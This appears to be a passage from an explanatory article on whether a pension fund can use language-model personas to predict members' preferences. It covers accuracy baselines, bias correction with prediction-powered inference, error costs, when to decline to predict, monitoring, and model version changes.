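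A persona with too little information about the person may be the most expensive difference to fix. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the two-hour interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. They consider the interview worthwhile when future questions will be close to what it covers, but not when, for example, an interview about fashion is used to predict exercise habits. A shorter interview might be enough. When they removed a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so the shortened transcripts kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic facts.

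### What local answers buy

The fund then needs to ask a random sample of its own members the questions it cares about. Their answers provide a mean for each question, a test of the predictor, and training data for a simpler method that might replace it.

Park and colleagues trained decision trees on different numbers of people's answers to each question. They also gave the trees each person's demographic information and other survey answers.

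| Other people's answers to the question | Accuracy of the trees | Compared with always choosing the most common answer (59.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.6% | 1.7 points lower |
| 50 | 60.9% | 1.6 points higher |
| 100 | 66.9% | 7.6 points higher |
| 200 | 69.8% | 10.5 points higher |
| 400 | 71.2% | 11.9 points higher |
| 841 | 72.6% | 13.3 points higher |

With 200 answers, the trees matched the language model that read the interviews. If the fund will ask the same question about thousands of members, collecting 200 answers may be cheaper than interviewing everyone. If it will ask hundreds of different questions once each, the language model has the advantage because it can predict without local answers.

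The digital-twin data show a similar pattern for individual differences. The ridge regression that Ahn and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same item explained 9.00 percent of the variance in deviations in the follow-up studies and 15.35 percent in Twin-2K-500. The language model explained 4.44 and 5.28 percent. Training on those answers gives the regression an advantage, but the fund can use the regression too if it can get such answers.

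The form of the persona also matters. When Park and colleagues converted each interview into a list of numbers and gave those numbers to the decision trees, accuracy was 61.6 percent, no better than with five demographic facts. The language model reached 69.4 percent from the same interviews. A local regression therefore suits records already in columns, while a language model is better at using what people say in their own words.

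Sometimes the available records are of little use to any method. In a follow-up to their earlier study of a Lithuanian workplace survey, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, fitted a regression to the answers of 163 employees, using 11 facts about each, such as age, education and position. They then used it to forecast the answers of 100 other employees. They scored these forecasts with the ranked probability score:

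RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)² / (K − 1)

K is the number of points on the scale, F_k is the forecast probability of an answer at or below point k, and O_k is 1 if the real answer was at or below k and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every point except the last, and lower scores are better. If Joan answers 4 on a five-point scale, a forecast that puts all its probability on 3 scores 0.25, and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 4 scores 0.06.

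The regression did only 1.0 percent better than using the answer frequencies of the 163 people as the prediction for each of the 100. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. All 14 did 6 to 55 percent worse than the answer frequencies. A fund whose records contain only facts of this kind should expect any predictor to reveal little about individuals, and would do better to collect more relevant information than to try another model.

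The fund should score the predictor against the same simple baselines: the answer frequencies of other members, a regression on members' records, and the model without a persona. It should also keep some answers out of all tuning. Wang and colleagues recommend counting every answer used to choose or adjust a predictor as part of the data needed to use it. A small sample is not enough for some purposes. With 200 people, a correlation on one question is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction, so the fund could not tell a correlation of 0.1 from zero.

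### Correcting a biased average

For the question about evening phone hours, the fund needs only an average. It can combine predictions for everyone with real answers from a few, using a method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Wang and colleagues write it, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ λŶ_i + (1/n) Σ (Y_j − λŶ_j)

The first sum covers N people who have only a prediction, Ŷ, and the second covers n people who also have a real answer, Y. The weight given to the predictions is λ, which is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the estimate is the average of the n real answers.

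Suppose the predictor says that 62 percent of 10,000 members want evening hours. The fund asks 200 other members, chosen at random. Of these, 48 percent want evening hours, but the predictor said that 60 percent would. It was 12 points too high in the sample, so with λ = 1 the fund subtracts 12 points:

0.62 + (0.48 − 0.60) = 0.50

The corrected estimate of 50 percent is free of the predictor's average bias, but it may still be less accurate than the 48 percent from the 200 answers alone. That depends on how well the predictions track who wants evening hours. If the correlation between predictions and answers is 0.2, the typical error of the corrected estimate is about 4.4 points, compared with 3.5 for the answers alone. The error is larger because most of the variation in the predictions is noise.

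A smaller λ avoids this. For these numbers the best value is about 0.2, which gives

0.2 × 0.62 + (0.48 − 0.2 × 0.60) = 0.484

At the best λ, the largest possible reduction in variance is

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers. With ρ = 0.2, the reduction is 3.9 percent, so 10,000 predictions and 200 answers are as precise as about 208 answers. With ρ = 0.6, they would be as precise as about 309.

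The same reasoning shows when predictions can make up for people who never answered. If the fund planned for N₀ answers and got only n, predictions can restore the planned precision only when

ρ² > 1 − n/N₀

Suppose an organization planned for answers from 200 members and got 180. Predictions for other members can make up for the missing 20 answers only if the correlation between predictions and actual answers exceeds 0.316. If the correlation is 0.4, the organization needs predictions for 300 other members. If it is 0.33, the organization needs about 2,000, and if it is 0.3, no number is enough.

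Wang and colleagues tried this on 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each time treating a tenth of the participants as if they had not answered. They repeated this 500 times for each experiment at its actual size. The predictions never made up for the missing answers, because the highest correlation was only 0.26.

They also tested a subject that should have been easier to predict, because it depends heavily on a fact in the persona. Democrats and Republicans each overestimate how much the other party dislikes and dehumanizes them, by 24 to 38 points in the original study. GPT-5.4's estimates of these gaps were off by an average of 26.5 points. Correcting them with 25 people's answers reduced the average error to 14.5 points, while 100 answers reduced it to 7.7 and 500 to 3.7. For Llama 4 Scout, the average error fell from 39.9 to 31.8 points with 25 answers, but was still 29.5 with 500.

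Wang and colleagues estimated the corrections from the original study's participants and applied them to predictions for the people in Twin-2K-500, who had never answered these questions. The figures therefore measure how close the corrected predictions came to the original participants' answers, not how accurate they were for the new group. For Llama 4 Scout, most of the remaining difference arose because the model made different predictions for the two groups, and more answers from the original group could not remove that part. The pension fund should therefore estimate its correction from its own members, since one that the seller estimated on a survey panel could make the predictions worse.

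### Why the correction does not repair individual predictions

Subtracting the same number from every prediction doesn't change the correlation across people. Suppose the predictor gives Joan a 70 percent chance of wanting evening hours and her colleague Ray a 50 percent chance. After the fund subtracts 12 points from every prediction, the figures are 58 and 38 percent. If Ray is keener than Joan, the predictor is still wrong about which of them to call in the evening.

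Local answers can also show that the predictions vary too much between people. The fund can then pull each one towards the average, which reduces the error when the model exaggerates small differences. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this by mixing each decision model's forecasts with other employees' answer frequencies, using weights fitted to the data. The forecasts got a weight of only 5 to 25 percent, which is the main reason mixing removed most of the harm they had done. After mixing, the models ranged from 0.5 percent worse than the answer frequencies to 0.9 percent better.

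Retraining can go further, because it can teach a predictor how members' records relate to their answers. It can improve individual predictions only if the records contain relevant information. It also produces a new predictor, which needs its own test on members left out of the training. This test is important because individual fidelity fell after fine-tuning in both digital-twin data sets.

### How much accuracy each use needs

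No single accuracy figure makes a predictor good enough. What matters is the cost of its errors and what the fund would otherwise do.

| Use | Cost of an error | Realistic alternative | What the predictor has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating demand for evening hours | Some staff work at the wrong times | Ask 200 members | A more precise estimate than the 200 answers give alone |
| Choosing which course to show Joan first | A moment of her attention | Show everyone the most popular course | Enough extra interest to cover its price |
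| Choosing a lump sum or monthly payments | Possibly income for life | Ask Joan, or use a default that she can change | Lower expected harm than either alternative |

Recommendations can be useful even if they are often wrong, because Joan can scroll past the bad ones. For the pension, even a predictor that was right 95 percent of the time would be a poor substitute for phoning someone who can answer.

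Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SAA*, apply this idea to three business problems: which products to offer, what price to charge, and how much stock to hold. They use a language model to simulate customers or demand, choose the action that would be best if the simulation were right, and then see how well that action does with real data. When the aim is to maximize a reward such as profit, their score is

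competitive ratio = (reward from the chosen action) / (reward from the best possible action)

If a price based on simulated customers earns $90 and the ideal price would have earned $100, the ratio is 0.9. The simulations led to better decisions than uninformed guesses and could compete with a small number of real observations. Simulations that matched the real distribution more closely by standard measures sometimes led to worse decisions.

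The stock problem shows why. If running out costs nine times as much per item as having one left over, a shop should hold enough to meet demand nine times out of ten. A simulation could be badly wrong about quiet weeks and still lead to the right order, while one that predicts average demand almost perfectly could leave the shop short in busy weeks. Baek and colleagues also found that personas can improve decisions even when the simulated answers do not match the individuals' own. This is encouraging for the fund's choice of which courses to offer, but it does not help with Joan's pension.

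The cost of errors can also reverse the ranking of two predictors. Suppose that, of 1,000 members who have not returned their forms, 800 want monthly payments and 200 want a lump sum. A lump sum paid by mistake is irreversible and costs the member $10,000 in tax and lost income. A member who gets monthly payments by mistake can switch later for $500.

| Method | Accuracy | Lump sums paid by mistake | Monthly payments by mistake | Total cost |
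|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 90% | 60 | 40 | $620,000 |
| Predictor B | 85% | 10 | 140 | $170,000 |
| Monthly payments for everyone | 80% | 0 | 200 | $100,000 |

Predictor A makes fewer mistakes than B but costs members more than three times as much, because more of its mistakes are irreversible. Using no prediction is the least accurate of the three methods, but it costs members the least. To cost less than that, a predictor would have to be right in more than 95.2 percent (10,000/10,500) of its lump-sum predictions. A's are right 73 percent of the time and B's 86 percent.

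Asking people is cheaper still. If a phone call costs $20 and everyone answers, the fund spends $20,000 and makes no mistakes. If only half of each group answers and the fund gives monthly payments to those who don't, the total is $70,000.

### When to decline to predict

A fund that can ask members what they want can call some of them and predict for the rest. If p is the probability that a member wants a lump sum, giving her monthly payments has an expected cost of $500 × p, and giving her a lump sum has an expected cost of $10,000 × (1 − p). The fund should call her when both expected costs are above the $20 cost of the call, which happens when p is between 4 and 99.8 percent. For the course recommendation, where a wrong guess might cost a few cents, the same rule would almost never justify a call.

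This rule works only if the probabilities are right. To show with 95 percent confidence that lump-sum predictions are wrong less than 0.2 percent of the time, the fund would need about 1,500 correct ones in a row. Predictor B makes 70 lump-sum predictions per 1,000 members, and 10 of those are wrong. So the fund should never pay a lump sum based on a prediction, and should use the predictor only to decide whom to call first.

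A language model's consistency is a poor guide to its accuracy. Park and colleagues ran their simulations twice with the interview and survey persona. The two runs gave the same survey answer 95 percent of the time, but the simulations matched people's real answers only 73 percent of the time. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked 31 ordinary language models to answer 20 times for each of up to 30 employees, and treated the repeated answers as a forecast. The repeated answers typically varied about as much as a choice between 1.4 equally likely options, compared with 3.9 for the real employees' answers to an item. All 31 models' forecasts were worse, by 41 to 104 percent, than forecasts based on how often other employees gave each answer.

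The probability that a model assigns to its answer can be more useful. In the crowdsourcing study by Chan and colleagues, predictions were more accurate when this probability was above 75 percent. The fund should still check any cut-off against its own members' answers, because a cut-off that worked for opinion questions may let through too many wrong predictions about pensions.

The fund should decline to predict a member's preference, whatever the probability is, if her record is nearly empty, if she belongs to a group that the local test left out, or if the question is unlike any the fund has tested. It should also publish how often it declines, and for whom. A predictor can look accurate because it skips every member whose preferences are hard to predict, and if nobody then calls those members, they get worse service than the rest.

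### Monitoring after adoption

Once the predictor is in use, the fund should keep asking a random sample of members what they want, including some for whom the predictor's confidence was high. Complaints are not a substitute for this, because a member who never changes the payments she was given may be satisfied or may not know that she had a choice.

With 100 answers a month, measured accuracy near 70 percent will typically vary by 4.6 points by chance. A fall of 10 points would probably show within a month or two, but a fall of 3 points could go unnoticed for most of a year. The fund can decide in advance how large a fall would make it stop using the predictor, to avoid arguing about it after a bad month.

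The fund should track the average error and the correlation across people separately, because they are corrected in different ways. If interest rates rise and lump sums become less attractive to everyone, the item mean will shift, and a few hundred new answers can correct the predicted mean. If the correlation falls, the personas may be out of date, and the fund needs new information about its members. In line with clinical reporting standards for medical models, the fund should also record where its data came from, how it measured the outcome, and which model version made each prediction.

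### When the underlying model changes

Switching to a new version of the language model means deciding again whether to use the predictor, even if the new version is better in general. Park and colleagues first built their simulations with GPT-4o and later rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the simulated survey answers divided by that of the real ones.

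| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey accuracy, interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% on retest |
| Average error in paid games, interview | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.21 on retest |
| Spread of survey answers, demographic facts | 0.94 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Spread of survey answers, interview | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Size of experimental effects, interview | 3.3 times too large | 5.2 times too large | 1 |

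The change improved survey accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points for every type of persona and improved the personality predictions. But it made the simulated answers less varied and the experimental effects more exaggerated. Detecting the real effect in the experiment on switched medicines requires 94 people per group, but a researcher who used interview simulations to plan it would have recruited 53 per group with GPT-4o and 20 with Claude Opus 5.5.

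The comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, because the GPT-4o version also used a longer prompt with step-by-step reasoning and notes the model had written in the role of various experts. But suppliers often change both together, so a customer would also see their combined effect.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines on their workplace survey. Their combined score measures how well the simulated answers reproduce features of the real ones, including their distribution, the correlations between items, and differences between groups. The newest release scored lower than its predecessor in eight lines, and in five of those the fall was larger than chance would explain. No line improved by more than chance would explain. Leaving out the noisiest part of the score changed the size of some falls but not the general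 direction. They advise validating each version separately.

In all three model families that Wang and colleagues compared, newer models estimated the gaps between the parties better. The average correlation across people rose in two of the families but fell slightly in the third, from 0.195 to 0.187. An upgrade can therefore improve the fund's estimate of demand for evening hours without improving its predictions about Joan.

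Some updates change little. One decision model in the Lithuanian study gave the same rounded answers as its predecessor 98 percent of the time. Before switching, the fund can check how much an update changes by running both versions on the same stored personas and questions. If they nearly always agree, a small check with fresh answers may be enough. If they often disagree, the fund has to score the new version against members' real answers, estimate the correction again, and reset the cut-offs for declining. It should ask the supplier to keep the old version running until that is done, and go back to calling people if that isn't possible.
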